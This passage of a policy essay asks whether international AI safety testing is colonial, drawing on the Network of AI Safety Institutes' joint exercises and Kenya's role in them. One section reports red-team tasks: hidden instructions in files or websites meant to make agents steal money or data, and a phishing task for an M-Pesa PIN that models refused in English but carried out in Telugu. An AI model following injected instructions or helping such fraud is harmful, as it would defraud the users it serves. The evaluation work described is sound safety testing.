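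But developers, not government institutes, arrange that work, and the current American and British tests of models' hacking and weapons abilities need little from poorer countries. If the institutes began testing seriously in African languages, they would need help from native speakers. A fair return for that help could include the results, a repaired model or the right to reuse the test, as well as wages.

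Slobodian stresses in The Ideas Letter that colonialism was also a process of exchange, however lopsided, so a bargain can give people some benefit and still be colonial. A better check is whether they would have agreed if they had known what their work or data was for and had been free to refuse.

Ahmed makes the fullest complaint about foreign standards in *The white saviour industrial complex and global AI governance*. She argues that Western countries export their ways of governing AI as "golden standards" and assume they will work everywhere. Countries that adopt them come to rely on outside experts instead of developing their own, and she regards imposing a single ethical outlook as a form of imperialism. Ahmed writes about AI governance in general, but her argument would apply to a regulator in Lusaka who had to approve a medical chatbot because it had passed an American test for bioweapons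 knowledge.

Ben Kereopa-Yorke, a Māori researcher, applies the charge of colonialism to AI safety itself. In Brookings' *Globalizing Perspectives on AI Safety* (2025), the transcript of a public discussion, he says that "the very idea of safety has been colonized" and asks whom it is for and what it protects them from. He complains that experts worry about controlling future systems while AI facilities consume up to 6% of district water supplies in a region short of water. He compares their attitude to *terra nullius*, the doctrine that let colonisers treat inhabited land as empty.

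His questions are good, but he draws the contrast too sharply. A model that can shut down a power station is a present danger to an island that has only one. Testing a model before release could do little about a data centre's water use, which the local government can limit when it decides whether to permit the building.

Another speaker in the discussion, Jam Kraprayoon of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, shares some of Ahmed's worries but doesn't mention colonialism. He said whole sections of the EU's AI Act may not suit countries that lack the capacity to enforce them. He also wanted tests of models' hacking abilities to draw on Southeast Asian knowledge of how criminals there operate, since scam centres in the region cost Americans billions of dollars a year. Standards that don't fit a country are a practical problem no matter who wrote them, but they are colonial only if someone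 imposes them.

Imposing a standard also differs from ignoring a danger. If the British institute tests for bioweapons but not for medical errors in Tigrinya, Ethiopia is still free to set its own standard and test for those errors itself. The British standard would be an imposition if, say, a lender refused to fund Ethiopia's clinics unless the country accepted British results. Zhang and Lu identify a less obvious way to impose a standard. Whoever designs a benchmark (a shared set of test questions) helps decide which knowledge counts, and a poorer country may adopt that benchmark because it can't afford to write its own.

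The sociologist Antonio Casilli wants more specific evidence before anyone calls a practice colonial. According to García Domínguez and Ortiz de Zárate Alcarazo, he would look for Western-style institutions in former colonies, the adoption of a colonial language, and the replacement of existing systems of knowledge and work. By that standard, English benchmarks and a Nairobi institute modelled on the British one would both be suspicious. But Kenyans may want such an institute for their own reasons, so its resemblance to the British one is weak evidence of colonialism unless they had no real choice about it.

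The question about standing comes directly from Ypi's account. A state has standing only if someone has to answer its complaints. Pakistan criticised the testing arrangements in Geneva in July 2026, but nobody had to reply. The American centre's duty to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology is also relevant, because states usually object to a foreign product by regulating it. All governments lobby for their exporters, so the duty isn't colonial by itself. It would look much worse if Washington gave test results only to states that promised not to regulate.

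Grace Chege of the ILINA Program, an African research group, told the Brookings discussion how dependence limits safety researchers on the continent. Many of them work with models that foreign companies share. The companies usually decide alone which parts of a model to release, and sometimes who may use them, while the leading AI countries increasingly want to withhold advanced models for national security reasons. A laboratory can keep using a model it has downloaded, but it can suddenly lose access to one that runs on a company's servers.

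Independence is also expensive, and Kraprayoon doubted that every country should build its own AI infrastructure, some of which might be out of date by the time it was finished. He suggested that advanced AI might be more like mRNA vaccines, which came mainly from the West and eventually reached the whole world, although he conceded that they could have reached poorer regions faster. Craig Ramlal, of the University of the West Indies, argued that countries need secure access to computing power much as they need secure energy. Kereopa-Yorke called generative AI "cognitive infrastructure" and thought that a country might never recover from leaving it to a foreign power.

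They were mostly arguing about dependence on models and computing, which is separate from dependence on somebody else's tests. A government that stopped reading the British institute's reports tomorrow would lose only the information in them. But if its regulators had relied on foreign certificates for ten years and trained no testers of their own, giving up those certificates would leave it with no tests at all.

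### Regimes that pass one test and fail another

Suppose an institute in London hires nurses in Dar es Salaam to write test questions in Swahili. It pays them London wages and sends Tanzania's health ministry every result. But it scores only the questions about weapons, discards those about medicine, and won't discuss this with the ministry, whose clinics can't afford any other model. The nurses get a fair return, but the institute imposes its own standard of harm and denies the ministry standing.

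A laboratory in Nairobi has a Kenyan board that chooses which harms to test for, pays everyone properly and has to answer complaints from patients. But the laboratory runs entirely on free computing from an American company, which can end the arrangement with a month's notice. Of the criteria for a colonial testing regime, the laboratory meets only dependence.

A start-up in Paris copies thousands of recorded calls to a Senegalese health programme and uses them to test software for French hospitals, without paying the callers. Nobody in Senegal uses the software, so the start-up imposes no standard there and creates no dependence. The callers can also take the start-up to court.

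The Paris start-up exploits people, but it could have done the same to callers in Lyon. The Nairobi laboratory has an unreliable supplier. Only the London institute's programme seems colonial, because the ministry can't make anyone answer its objection. Unfair bargains, unsuitable standards and harmful dependence also occur between equals, who can protest, bargain or sue. It is therefore reasonable to call a testing regime colonial only if it denies the other party standing and also fails at least one of the other tests.

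By this rule, the present American and British programmes are a doubtful case of colonialism. They give excluded states no standing, but they take little from those states, which remain free to set their own standards and ignore the results. "Neglect" describes this better, and people can object to neglect under the all-affected principle without proving that it is colonial. A joint programme that used speakers and data from poorer countries could be more colonial than the present ones, depending on who designed the tests and controlled the scores.

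The rule is uncomfortable to apply to Britain. When its institute briefly lost access to new American models in September 2026, the loss exposed a damaging dependence and the lack of any formal right to object. But Britain can bargain with its intelligence, money and old alliance to get an answer without a formal right to one, whereas Malawi would need that right.

### Testing without territory or conquest

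The Ideas Letter essay makes a good case against using the language of empire for technology at all. Slobodian gives the classic definition of an empire as a large, expanding state that rules diverse peoples through hierarchy, and most historians think no such states remain. The former colonies have their own flags and seats at the UN. He thinks that calling the power of multinational companies "empire" does no harm but adds little to the analysis, and that much of the term's appeal is emotional. He also notes that people under colonial rule could hardly miss that they were subordinated, whereas people often don't notice that their data is being harvested until someone points it out. Testing is even harder to notice, since presumably very few people in Malawi have heard of the British institute.

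Defenders of the term can reply that Ypi places the wrong of colonialism in the terms of a relationship, so soldiers and borders aren't essential to it. They can also cite Slobodian's own history, in which companies with royal charters carried out early conquests and later empires often governed through local authorities at the lowest possible cost. The absence of a foreign governor therefore doesn't rule out colonialism.

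But this reply stretches the concept a long way. If a relationship can be colonial without land, force or officials, the conditions on a loan or the rules of a trade treaty may qualify too. Some critics would welcome that result, and Slobodian himself grants that "empire" can help to mobilise people against real injustices. But a health ministry that wants test results a month earlier will probably do better to ask for them than to try first to persuade British officials that their testing regime is colonial.

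### The choices of Southern governments

The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticises talk of decolonisation for neglecting what Africans themselves decide and do. If colonialism explains everything, African governments appear only as its victims and never as responsible for their own policies.

Many standard examples of digital colonialism involve a local decision. South African provincial departments gave Microsoft its contracts. Birhane warns that Kenya's biometric identity scheme could shut out minorities who have long struggled to get the necessary documents, but the Kenyan state chose the scheme. Southern governments also have different aims in testing. Kenya belongs to the Network, India is reportedly among the countries with access to Mythos, and Pakistan wants new norms under the UN. Giving India a seat as the representative of the Global South would do little to reassure Pakistan.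 Zhang and Lu add that countries are divided internally, since a well-paid technology worker and a content moderator in the same country have very different dealings with AI.

A defender of the colonial frame can accept all of this. Slobodian criticises writers on digital empire for neglecting the comprador class, the local middlemen through whom empires worked, but the existence of that class also shows that local cooperation is compatible with colonial rule. Ahmed finds a similar group in South Africa, where members of a privileged minority with generous funding present themselves internationally as the voice of Africans. She argues that they benefit from the present arrangement and have little reason to challenge it.

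The charge of colonialism becomes impossible to refute if a government that rejects a Western test counts as resisting colonialism and one that accepts it counts as collaborating. Critics can avoid this by asking what would have happened if the government had refused. If Kenya could have turned down a joint test and still received warnings about dangerous models, its participation was a real choice, and Kenyans can hold their own government responsible for the terms it accepted.

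### Chinese power

Kwet plays down Chinese power. He cites the economist Sean Starrs, who found that among the world's largest listed companies, American companies took 76% of the profits in software and IT services and Chinese companies took 10%. Kwet adds that most Chinese technology companies dominate only at home, with exceptions such as Huawei's 5G equipment, Hikvision's cameras and TikTok. But his essay predates the spread of generative AI, so it is poor evidence about frontier models, which companies in both countries now build.

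Other writers do include China. CCCB Lab's *Countering Digital Colonialism* describes the Digital Silk Road, a Chinese programme of technology projects abroad, as extending digital authoritarianism. When Birhane mentions facial recognition in Harare, Zimbabwe's capital, she cites a report that the government was getting the technology from China. An argument aimed only at Washington and London would miss much of this. The American centre's testing agreements are all with American developers, so they don't protect a clinic in Harare that uses a Chinese model, and giving Zimbabwe a say in those tests wouldn't change that.

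The same four questions apply to Beijing, since none of them depends on who does the testing. Some authors define digital colonialism by past colonial rule, which might excuse conduct in a Chinese company that they would condemn in a British one, because China had no colonies in Africa and lost territory to European powers itself. That history helps to explain why some countries are now so weak, but the charge of colonialism has to rest on how others treat them today. If a Chinese developer tested a model only for answers that might offend its own government, sold it to Zimbabwean clinics that had no alternative and refused to hear their complaints, patients there would have the same grievance as if the developer were American.

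## Who designs, runs and scores shared international tests

Whether a joint testing programme is colonial depends largely on who writes the questions, who runs the models and who decides what counts as a failure. The Network has run three joint testing exercises, and its reports name Kenya as a participant in two of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines those exercises alongside a set of African AI evaluations. It concludes that African institutions often supply languages, data and tasks while others control the computing and the scoring rules. Adan, the lead author, argued in 2023 for including the Global South in AI governance.

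The Network wanted the exercises to improve its members' methods. They were not pre-deployment tests, and no company's release decision depended on the results. The exercises are good evidence of how governments divide such work among themselves, but only indirect evidence about confidential tests of unreleased models.

### The three exercises

*Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, describes the Network's November 2024 pilot as a "proof-of-concept". The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested a version of Llama, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The American part tested the model's knowledge in 14 languages, and the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

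An exercise to test whether safeguards hold outside English followed in February 2025. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two openly available models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, other crime and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Safeguards were generally a little weaker in other languages than in English.

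The July 2025 exercise tested agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers two strands, one on fraud and leaks of sensitive information and the other on hacking. In the fraud and leaks strand, two unnamed models each attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages. In some tasks the user openly asked for help with a crime, while in others the request was harmless but a file or website contained hidden instructions to steal money or data. On average, the better model passed about 46% of the tasks and the other about 23%, although some failures were technical rather than dangerous.

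The members' recorded roles, as Adan and colleagues coded them, were as follows:

| | Pilot, November 2024 | Languages, February 2025 | Agents, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led and ran models | United States, Britain, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Singapore, Britain |
| Ran models without leading | Not recorded | Australia | Australia, France, South Korea, EU |
| Took part with no recorded model runs | Not recorded | Canada, Kenya, France, South Korea, EU, United States | Canada, Kenya, Japan |

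### How Adan and colleagues measure control

Adan and colleagues assess an evaluation along four dimensions: power, access, adequacy and independence.

Power over shared tests consists of design authority and infrastructure authority, and design authority divides further into framework authority and content authority. Framework authority is the power to decide which harms to test for, how to measure them and how to score the results. In the agent exercise, for example, it was unclear whether an agent may send a patient's details to a doctor without removing the patient's name. Whoever settles such questions for everyone has framework authority, while someone who writes a task about patient records for others to score has only content authority.

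Access means the terms on which evaluators get computing power and models, including how long the access lasts, who can withdraw it, and whether evaluators run the model themselves or study outputs someone else produced. An evaluation is adequate if it is rigorous enough for its purpose and suits the place where its results are meant to be used. Evaluators are independent if they can choose what to test, run and repeat the tests, publish the results and continue their work without anyone's approval.

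To find African cases, the researchers searched for evaluations carried out between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 possible sources, examined 47 closely and kept 12 projects. Each project had to evaluate something identifiable and concern African languages, institutions, users or settings. It also needed enough public documentation to assess at least two of the four dimensions. Three researchers coded every project separately, then discussed their differences until they agreed, but they don't report how often they initially disagreed.

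They sorted the projects by who held the two kinds of authority:

| Name of the group | Design authority | Infrastructure authority | Projects | Independence of the African evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Outsiders, or shared | Outsiders | 4 | None or minimal in the two they rated |
| Dependent innovation | African | Outsiders, or none used | 5 | Partial in the three that ran models |
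| Constrained independence | African | African, or partly so | 3 | High in two, partial in one |

The dataset on joint exercises has one record for each member in each exercise. It has 29 records because all ten members count for the first two exercises and the United States did not take part in the third. Seven records list no role because the pilot's report names only the three leaders. The two datasets overlap because Kenya's part in the language and agent exercises accounts for two of the twelve African projects.

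### What the African projects add

Adan and colleagues rate two projects as highly independent, both of them modest. Sunbird AI, a Ugandan organisation, studied how much recorded speech a system needs to recognise Kinyarwanda and Kikuyu. It designed, ran and published the study itself, using about 20 hours of high-end computing paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. In the other project, South African universities tested models on more than 115,000 tweets in five languages, using their own computers, some rented ones and volunteer labour.

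At the other extreme, hospitals in Malawi, Egypt, Uganda, Ghana and Algeria supplied fetal ultrasound scans from 120 patients, which researchers in Spain used to test whether a model trained on European scans would work in Africa. Ten people from African institutions received co-author credit for collecting images, but none had a documented part in the design or analysis. The model ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, so the need for expensive computing did not keep the hospitals out. Adan and colleagues see this as data colonialism in Couldry and Mejias's sense, because Africa supplied knowledge but gained no ability to evaluate AI in return.

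They also report that design authority alone never gave a project more than partial independence. They concede that their definitions partly build in the link between infrastructure and independence, and present this finding as what the cases add. But their rating scale guarantees this finding too, because it defines "partial" independence as controlling the design and publication while relying on infrastructure that somebody else can withdraw. A team with design authority and borrowed computing therefore couldn't have received a higher rating, whatever happened during its project.

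The classification of infrastructure is also debatable. A foundation grant counts as the evaluator's own resource, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the funded period, while credits from a technology company are supposed to count as partial control. Lelapa AI, a South African company that used free Microsoft credits, gets that partial rating, but AfroBench, a benchmark for 64 African languages that used Google and OpenAI credits, is rated as depending entirely on outsiders. Both still end up rated partially independent, so the inconsistency affects how they are grouped more than the conclusion.

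The cases show what position African evaluators held in a small set of well-documented projects. Only two of the ten projects that tested models or benchmarks had both kinds of authority. None of the twelve projects reports having secured computing power for work beyond the current project. None of the benchmarking teams reports access to a model before its release, so any faults they found came after the developer had decided to release it.

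### Who ran the models

Adan and colleagues found that the leading institutes ran the models in every exercise. By their coding, leaders ran models in all eight of their roles, while other members did so in only 5 of the 14 remaining roles on record. The exercises' own reports largely support this. But the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) names Japan as a leader of the agent exercise, in which Japan has no recorded model runs. Seah and colleagues' report, which is the better authority on who did what, names only Singapore and Britain as leaders.

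Neither Kenya nor Canada ran models in the two exercises for which Kenya's role is recorded. Canada's staff analysed Cantonese and Farsi in the language exercise, and Farsi and Telugu in the agent exercise, though Adan and colleagues' record of Canada's work omits Telugu. Canada is rich and has a strong AI research community. It was also hardly on the margins of the Network, which published the agent results to accompany a meeting in Vancouver, according to the European Commission.

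It was also common to take part without running any models. Six of the seven members that didn't lead the language exercise ran none in it, and neither did three of the seven in the agent exercise. If jobs had been assigned at random, each of those members would have had a 37% chance (6/7 × 3/7) of running no models in either exercise. Kenya's record is therefore weak evidence that anyone kept it from running models.

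One comparison does look worse. Of the four members that contributed substantially to the agent exercise's design without leading it, only Kenya ran no models. But four is a very small number, and Adan and colleagues concede that documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada chose their roles or had no alternative. Seah and colleagues say members split up the hacking analysis "for efficient division of resources" but don't explain who decided on the split.

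An institute that runs the models itself can repair a faulty task and quickly try again, whereas one that works from finished outputs has to report the fault and hope that somebody else repeats the test. The Kenyan team found that many Kiswahili tasks on sensitive information failed for technical reasons, such as a missing file, which revealed little about whether the model was safe. The published results for each language and model in this strand came from a single run.

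Kenya could have repeated the language exercise without Singapore's permission, though it would have needed computing and staff time. Singapore had put the prompts and measures into Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit, for public use, and anyone could obtain the two models. Adan and colleagues therefore understate Kenya's freedom when they say the records show no right for it to repeat the exercise.

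In a later test, the Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) agreed on a common set of scenarios to test whether agents leak data during ordinary tasks, and each institute then built its own system for running them. Korea had run no models in the earlier language exercise and only variations on Singapore's tests in the agent exercise. A country with a junior role in an early exercise can therefore take on a larger one later, although this may be easier for a rich country.

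### Kenya's fraud tasks

In the language exercise, Kenya judged the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. For the agent exercise, its staff wrote ten new fraud tasks, about one in eight of the fraud tasks used, and the simulated tools for them. Adan and colleagues count France as the other member that contributed new tasks without leading, but the French tasks came from AgentDojo, an existing public benchmark. Kenya seems to have been the only non-leading member to write tasks from scratch.

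One Kenyan task told the agent to pose as customer service for Safaricom, a telephone company, and get a customer to enter the PIN for M-Pesa, its mobile-money service, on a fake website. Both models refused in English, but the Canadian team that analysed the results found that both carried out the same task in Telugu. Singapore's staff adapted such tasks for India by replacing M-Pesa with Airtel Money. Kenya's knowledge of local fraud helped to expose a weakness that matters to Telugu speakers in India, which is not a member of the Network.

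This is a real but limited share of design authority. Kenya could add a kind of fraud it knew about, but fraud was already one of the two risks the strand covered. A task about unfair credit scoring would not have fitted. Singapore also wrote the guide defining which kinds of behaviour passed and which failed.

### Who scored the answers

The institutes used AI models as automatic judges and compared their verdicts with those of human speakers of each language. In the agent exercise, the two sets of verdicts differed most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues conclude that the leaders' tools did worst on the languages of the participants with the least control over infrastructure, though they say they can't show that one caused the other.

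The exercises' reports don't support even that pattern very well. Singapore, which led the strand and ran its tests, contributed the analysis of Hindi. Canada contributed the analyses of Telugu, where the judges did badly, and Farsi, where they did better. In the language exercise, disagreement was highest for Japanese, at 18.9%, even though Japan helped lead it. Kiswahili wasn't among the six languages with more than 5% disagreement.

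Mandarin doesn't fit the pattern either. Australia ran models in both exercises, yet its section of the agent report gives higher rates of disagreement for Mandarin than Kenya's section gives for Kiswahili. On leaks of sensitive information, the two judges disagreed with people in 52% and 65% of Mandarin cases, while each disagreed in about 45% of Kiswahili cases. The Australian team attributes part of the Mandarin disagreement to cases that people couldn't assess. The main comparison leaves those cases out, so the figures may not be directly comparable.

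People also had the final say on the safety results, because the institutes reported the human verdict whenever it differed from the automatic judge's. Kenyan staff therefore decided whether each Kiswahili answer passed, although they had to apply Singapore's guide. The exercises achieved one of their aims, which was to find out how unreliable automatic judges are.

Unreliable judges would do much more harm in a programme that had no Kiswahili speakers. When the judges were wrong, they were usually too lenient. For instance, they passed an agent that had started a fraud and then stopped to ask a question. An institute that relied on them alone might report that a model was safer in Kiswahili than it was. That risk is a stronger reason to include Kenyan evaluators than any count of who ran which model.

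### The paradox of participation

In 2022 Png, who co-wrote *Decolonial AI*, described a "paradox of participation". As Adan and colleagues explain it, people from the Global South formally join efforts to govern AI but have no part in setting priorities or allocating resources. Joining without influence may even make matters worse, because the organisers can point to their new members as proof that they have consulted widely.

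Adan and colleagues think the joint exercises reproduce this paradox. The description fits Kenya's role in the language exercise fairly well, since Singapore chose the instruments and ran all the main tests. But the institutes discussed the harm categories together, and Vij and colleagues mention that discussions among the institutes changed the scoring, for example by adding a label for answers that didn't fit any category. The description fits the agent exercise less well, because without Kenya's work the tasks would have been different in every language.

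The paradox is also hard to establish from a list of jobs. Adan and colleagues' records would have the same entry for a member that translated prompts because it wanted that job and for one that did so after asking to run models and being refused. The researchers plan to conduct some interviews, which could distinguish the two cases.

They recommend that each participant lead at least one group of tasks, including the scoring, and receive models and computing directly. Participants should also be free to publish separately and to keep using what they helped build. These conditions are sensible even if Kenya was content with its role, because they would make that role easier to change later.

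### Evaluation outside the Network

*Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, July 2026) covers audits of AI systems already in use in the Global South. Galdon Clavell and Magaard counted fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of such systems over ten years across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found no fully published audit in sub-Saharan Africa. This is consistent with the twelve African projects, most of which tested models or benchmarks rather than a system that a hospital or welfare office was using.

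Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that the main obstacle is funding rather than ability. They expect auditors to appear once someone pays for audits, and they suggest that the development banks and foundations that fund many of these systems could make an audit a condition of their money. They published through the foundation of Eticas, which carries out audits and would benefit from this remedy. Adan and colleagues say instead that more resources on the same terms would not change who has control. The two positions are fairly close, because money can bring control if the funder doesn't keep it. Sunbird, for example, became highly independent through a grant that let it design the study itself.

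Some of their claims about the Network are wrong. They say it has eleven members, but the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists ten. They also describe the *International AI Safety Report* as the Network's first report. That report grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, and its interim version appeared in May 2024, six months before the Network was founded. They say the institutes look only at dangers such as biological weapons, hacking, loss of control and election interference, but the joint tests also covered fraud, privacy and copyright. None of these errors affects their count of audits, and they are right that the joint exercises didn't examine any system in use.

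They count Singapore as part of the Global South because they define it by region. On that definition, a Southern member had the most control over the joint exercises. If Singapore belongs with the rich countries instead, as its income suggests, Kenya was the only Southern member. Either way, Singapore led all three exercises, so it is too simple to say that Western governments ran them.

Their cases also show that evaluators who are independent of foreign laboratories may still need the cooperation of a government at home. Eticas audited a Latin American country's system that had scored 3.9 million children to predict which were at risk, and found that in practice it detected poverty. Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, but the report never became public. Amnesty International tried to audit a system used by the Indian state of Telangana but couldn't get access.

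### Whether the record fits the colonial charge

The four tests for a colonial regime concern fair return, imposed standards, standing to object and costly dependence.

Kenya supplied translation, scoring, new tasks and analysis. In return, four of its staff became named co-authors, and everyone gained access to the findings and to the tools from the language exercise. But the reports conceal which results belong to which model. Vij and colleagues found that the two models' safety results in Kiswahili differed by as much as 31 percentage points, but a Kenyan bank can't use that finding to choose the safer one. French and Japanese banks have the same problem with the results in their languages. The published reports don't state who paid for the work.

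The standards came mostly from outside Kenya. The language exercise drew on prompts from an industry consortium, a Japanese research institute and Meta, and Singapore wrote the scoring guide. But the standards sometimes failed to suit rich members too. The Canadian team complained that a prompt about violating the copyright of *The Waste Land* made no sense under Canadian law, because T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired there in 2016. No one required Kenya to buy or approve a model because of its results.

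The two reports give little evidence either way on whether Kenya had real standing. Members could suggest changes, and Australia and France added measures to the agent exercise. Feedback on the language exercise led Singapore to keep the automatic verdicts out of the main scoring sheet, so that they wouldn't influence the people scoring answers. But neither report describes a rule that obliged the leaders to answer objections, or any Kenyan objection that they ignored.

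Kenya's dependence was limited, since it could leave the exercises and keep its staff, its fraud tasks and the public toolkit, though it might struggle to find computing power for tests of the same size. There is no sign that anyone pressed Kenya to join the Network, and India and most African states have stayed outside it. Kenya may have had poor alternatives, but its role grew from one exercise to the next, which would be strange if the leaders were trying to keep it subordinate.

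A regime counts as colonial only if it denies the other party standing and also fails at least one of the other tests. The published record doesn't show that Kenya was denied standing, so it doesn't support the charge of colonialism. It does support a smaller complaint, that Kenya was a junior partner whose influence depended on what the leaders chose to accept. Better evidence could change this conclusion, for example evidence that Kenya had asked to run its own tests and Singapore or Britain had refused without giving a reason.

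Adan and colleagues apply the term "extractive collaboration" to any team that holds neither design nor infrastructure authority, whether or not anyone took something without a fair return, so their use of the term isn't evidence of such a wrong. By that definition, it would also describe Canada in both exercises, and even the United States in February 2025, when the American institute ran no models and only commented on the hacking analysis.

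The same division of work would be harder to defend in a confidential test of an unreleased model. In the joint exercises, Kenyan staff could read every Kiswahili answer and overrule the automatic judge. If Kenya sent its ten fraud tasks to London for a confidential test, British testers could run and score them without showing the Kenyans anything. Kenya would have contributed the same work but couldn't tell whether the testers had used the tasks at all, translated them correctly or judged the answers sensibly. An agreement that let Kenyan staff see the answers to their own tasks would solve most of this without giving Kenya access to the model.

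## The argument from competence

Kenyan staff wrote new fraud tasks for the Network's agent exercise, but Singapore and Britain ran them. Defenders of the present arrangement can say that this was a sensible division of work, and that confidential tests of unreleased models should also stay with the few governments able to do them well. Their argument has three premises:

1. Testing a frontier model protects people only if the testers are good enough to find its dangers.
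2. Few governments have the staff, computing and secure facilities to do this.
3. A danger that testers miss may harm people everywhere, including people in excluded states.
4. So the capable governments should do the testing, for everyone's sake.

The argument is more than an excuse for keeping a privilege, because its third premise appeals to the same interests as the all-affected principle. A Malawian whose bank runs on foreign software has a strong interest in having the best available people examine a model that could break into that software. If her own government would do the job worse, she has little reason to want it to examine the model. She would likewise want the most competent people to inspect the engines of an aircraft she was about to board.

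### Knowing better and having the right to decide

The argument from competence is a more modest form of the general case for expert rule. Plato thought that those with knowledge should govern, and he compared a badly governed city to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has studied navigation. A milder version appears in the American debate about testing. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press in November 2026 that she hoped the government would employ "technocratic experts" to make policy in the way that "best serves the American public".

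The philosopher David Estlund set out the standard objection in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He grants that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this alone gives them any right to rule. He calls the step from expertise to authority the expert/boss fallacy. A surgeon may know much better than her patient whether an operation is wise, but she still needs the patient's consent to operate.

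Siegel Singh's remark shows one reason the step fails. An expert can work out how to serve the American public, but her training doesn't establish that she should serve Americans rather than Malawians, so somebody has to give her that aim.

Estlund's objection applies to only part of testing. A surgeon needs a patient's consent to operate, but a radiologist doesn't need the patient's agreement about what a scan shows. Similarly, running a test well doesn't amount to ruling anyone. The objection matters when the testers, or the officials above them, decide which dangers are worth looking for and how much risk other people should bear.

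### What the leading institutes spend

The AI Security Institute gives its budget as £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million. It has more than 100 technical staff and priority access to public computing worth over £1.5 billion. Its interim director was previously chief AI officer of GCHQ, a British intelligence agency, and its research leaders have led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced a further £120 million for the institute in October.

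The American centre is much smaller. In its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, NIST gives the centre's base budget as $11 million and asks for $16 million more to pay for 34 new posts, including five evaluation scientists and two senior specialists in cyber offence. NIST has 93 posts for all its work on AI, including the centre's. A bill in the House of Representatives would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). The bill's Republican backers hope to pass it before Democrats take control of the House in January.

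Institutes in the Global South are at an earlier stage. *Exploring AISIs for the Global South*, from the Centre for Communication Governance in India, surveys existing and upcoming institutes, including those in India, Brazil and Kenya. It warns that Southern countries now setting up institutes may lack resources or have trouble allocating them.

Even if these countries had the political will to close the gap, their small economies could keep it large. Britain spends about 0.0024% of its GDP on its institute. If Kenya spent the same share, its institute would have about $3 million a year. São Tomé and Príncipe's would have about $20,000, roughly a seventh of what NIST expects to pay one of its less senior AI research scientists.

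Lower wages would close only part of this gap, because pay and benefits make up only about a third of the extra $16 million that NIST wants. Most of the rest would go on contracts, services and equipment. Computing is also scarce in the places that need it most. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, count about 260 data centres in Africa, fewer than 6% of the number in the United States. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the obstacle to testing, because the most advanced closed models usually run on their developers' own servers. A tester with access to one needs money or free credits more than a data centre.

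So the second premise is largely true, but it doesn't favour only the governments that have access now. In April 2026, Britain had the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). Japan, Canada and France also have institutes, money and good engineers, so lack of competence is not an obvious reason to exclude them.

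The argument is particularly awkward for the US government. The Associated Press reports that the American centre lost one director within days of his appointment in April and the next after a few months, and that other staff have left. If competence decided who should test, the United States would have some reason to defer to Britain. But when the White House put its own testers ahead of the British in September, it appealed to the companies' nationality, which is a claim based on ownership. The centre's small budget understates American ability, because the centre can call on experts from other agencies, but nobody argued that Britain would do the job badly.

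### Running a test, choosing it and judging the result

The argument treats testing as a single technical job. It actually includes at least three kinds of decision, and they call for different knowledge.

Running the test is the most technical part of testing a model. Someone has to set up a simulated network, get the model to use its full abilities, and notice when it fails a task because a file is missing rather than because it is behaving well. A government without these skills should leave this part to one that has them.

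Choosing what to test is only partly a technical decision. An engineer can say whether a proposed test is feasible and what it would cost, but engineering expertise doesn't settle whether to spend the next month on power stations or on medical advice in Amharic. In its budget request, for example, NIST asks for $16 million, including $5 million for research and published evaluations that promote AI which "protects free speech and American values". The request also lists "global adoption of American AI" among the purposes of the centre's expansion. These are political aims, and elected governments are entitled to have them, but a Kenyan official can be as technically competent as an American one and have different aims.

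The people who choose these priorities aren't always experts either. The Associated Press points out that David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who first led AI policy in President Trump's second term, came from technology investment, not the technical evaluation of models. Non-experts can set the direction of American policy, as they do for most policy, because they can ask experts what is possible, and a minister in Malawi could do the same.

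Judging whether a risk is acceptable is the least technical of the three. Suppose testers estimate a 1% chance that a new model will put a country's mobile-money system out of action for a week. The same model will give two million children cheap tutoring for a year. The testers may be the best people to estimate the 1%, but they have no special skill in weighing a week without mobile money against a year of better lessons. Whether the risk is acceptable also depends on who would go without mobile money and whose children would get the lessons.

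A defender could accept all this and object that the three tasks are hard to keep apart in practice. People who have never run a test tend to ask for impossible ones or misread the results. An official who sees that a model completed a simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts may conclude that it has a 30% chance of breaking into the central bank, which doesn't follow. Competent testers can deal with much of this problem by explaining their results and rejecting questions that no test could answer, as British testers already have to do for British ministers.

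### Local knowledge as competence

The first premise also supports including outsiders, because testers can't find a danger they don't recognise. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026), a record of a meeting at India's AI Impact Summit, includes an example from Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation. In some local languages, the expression for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water". A health chatbot that took the words literally might miss an emergency. A tester who didn't know the expression would be unlikely to include it in a test, and might approve a wrong answer if it came up.

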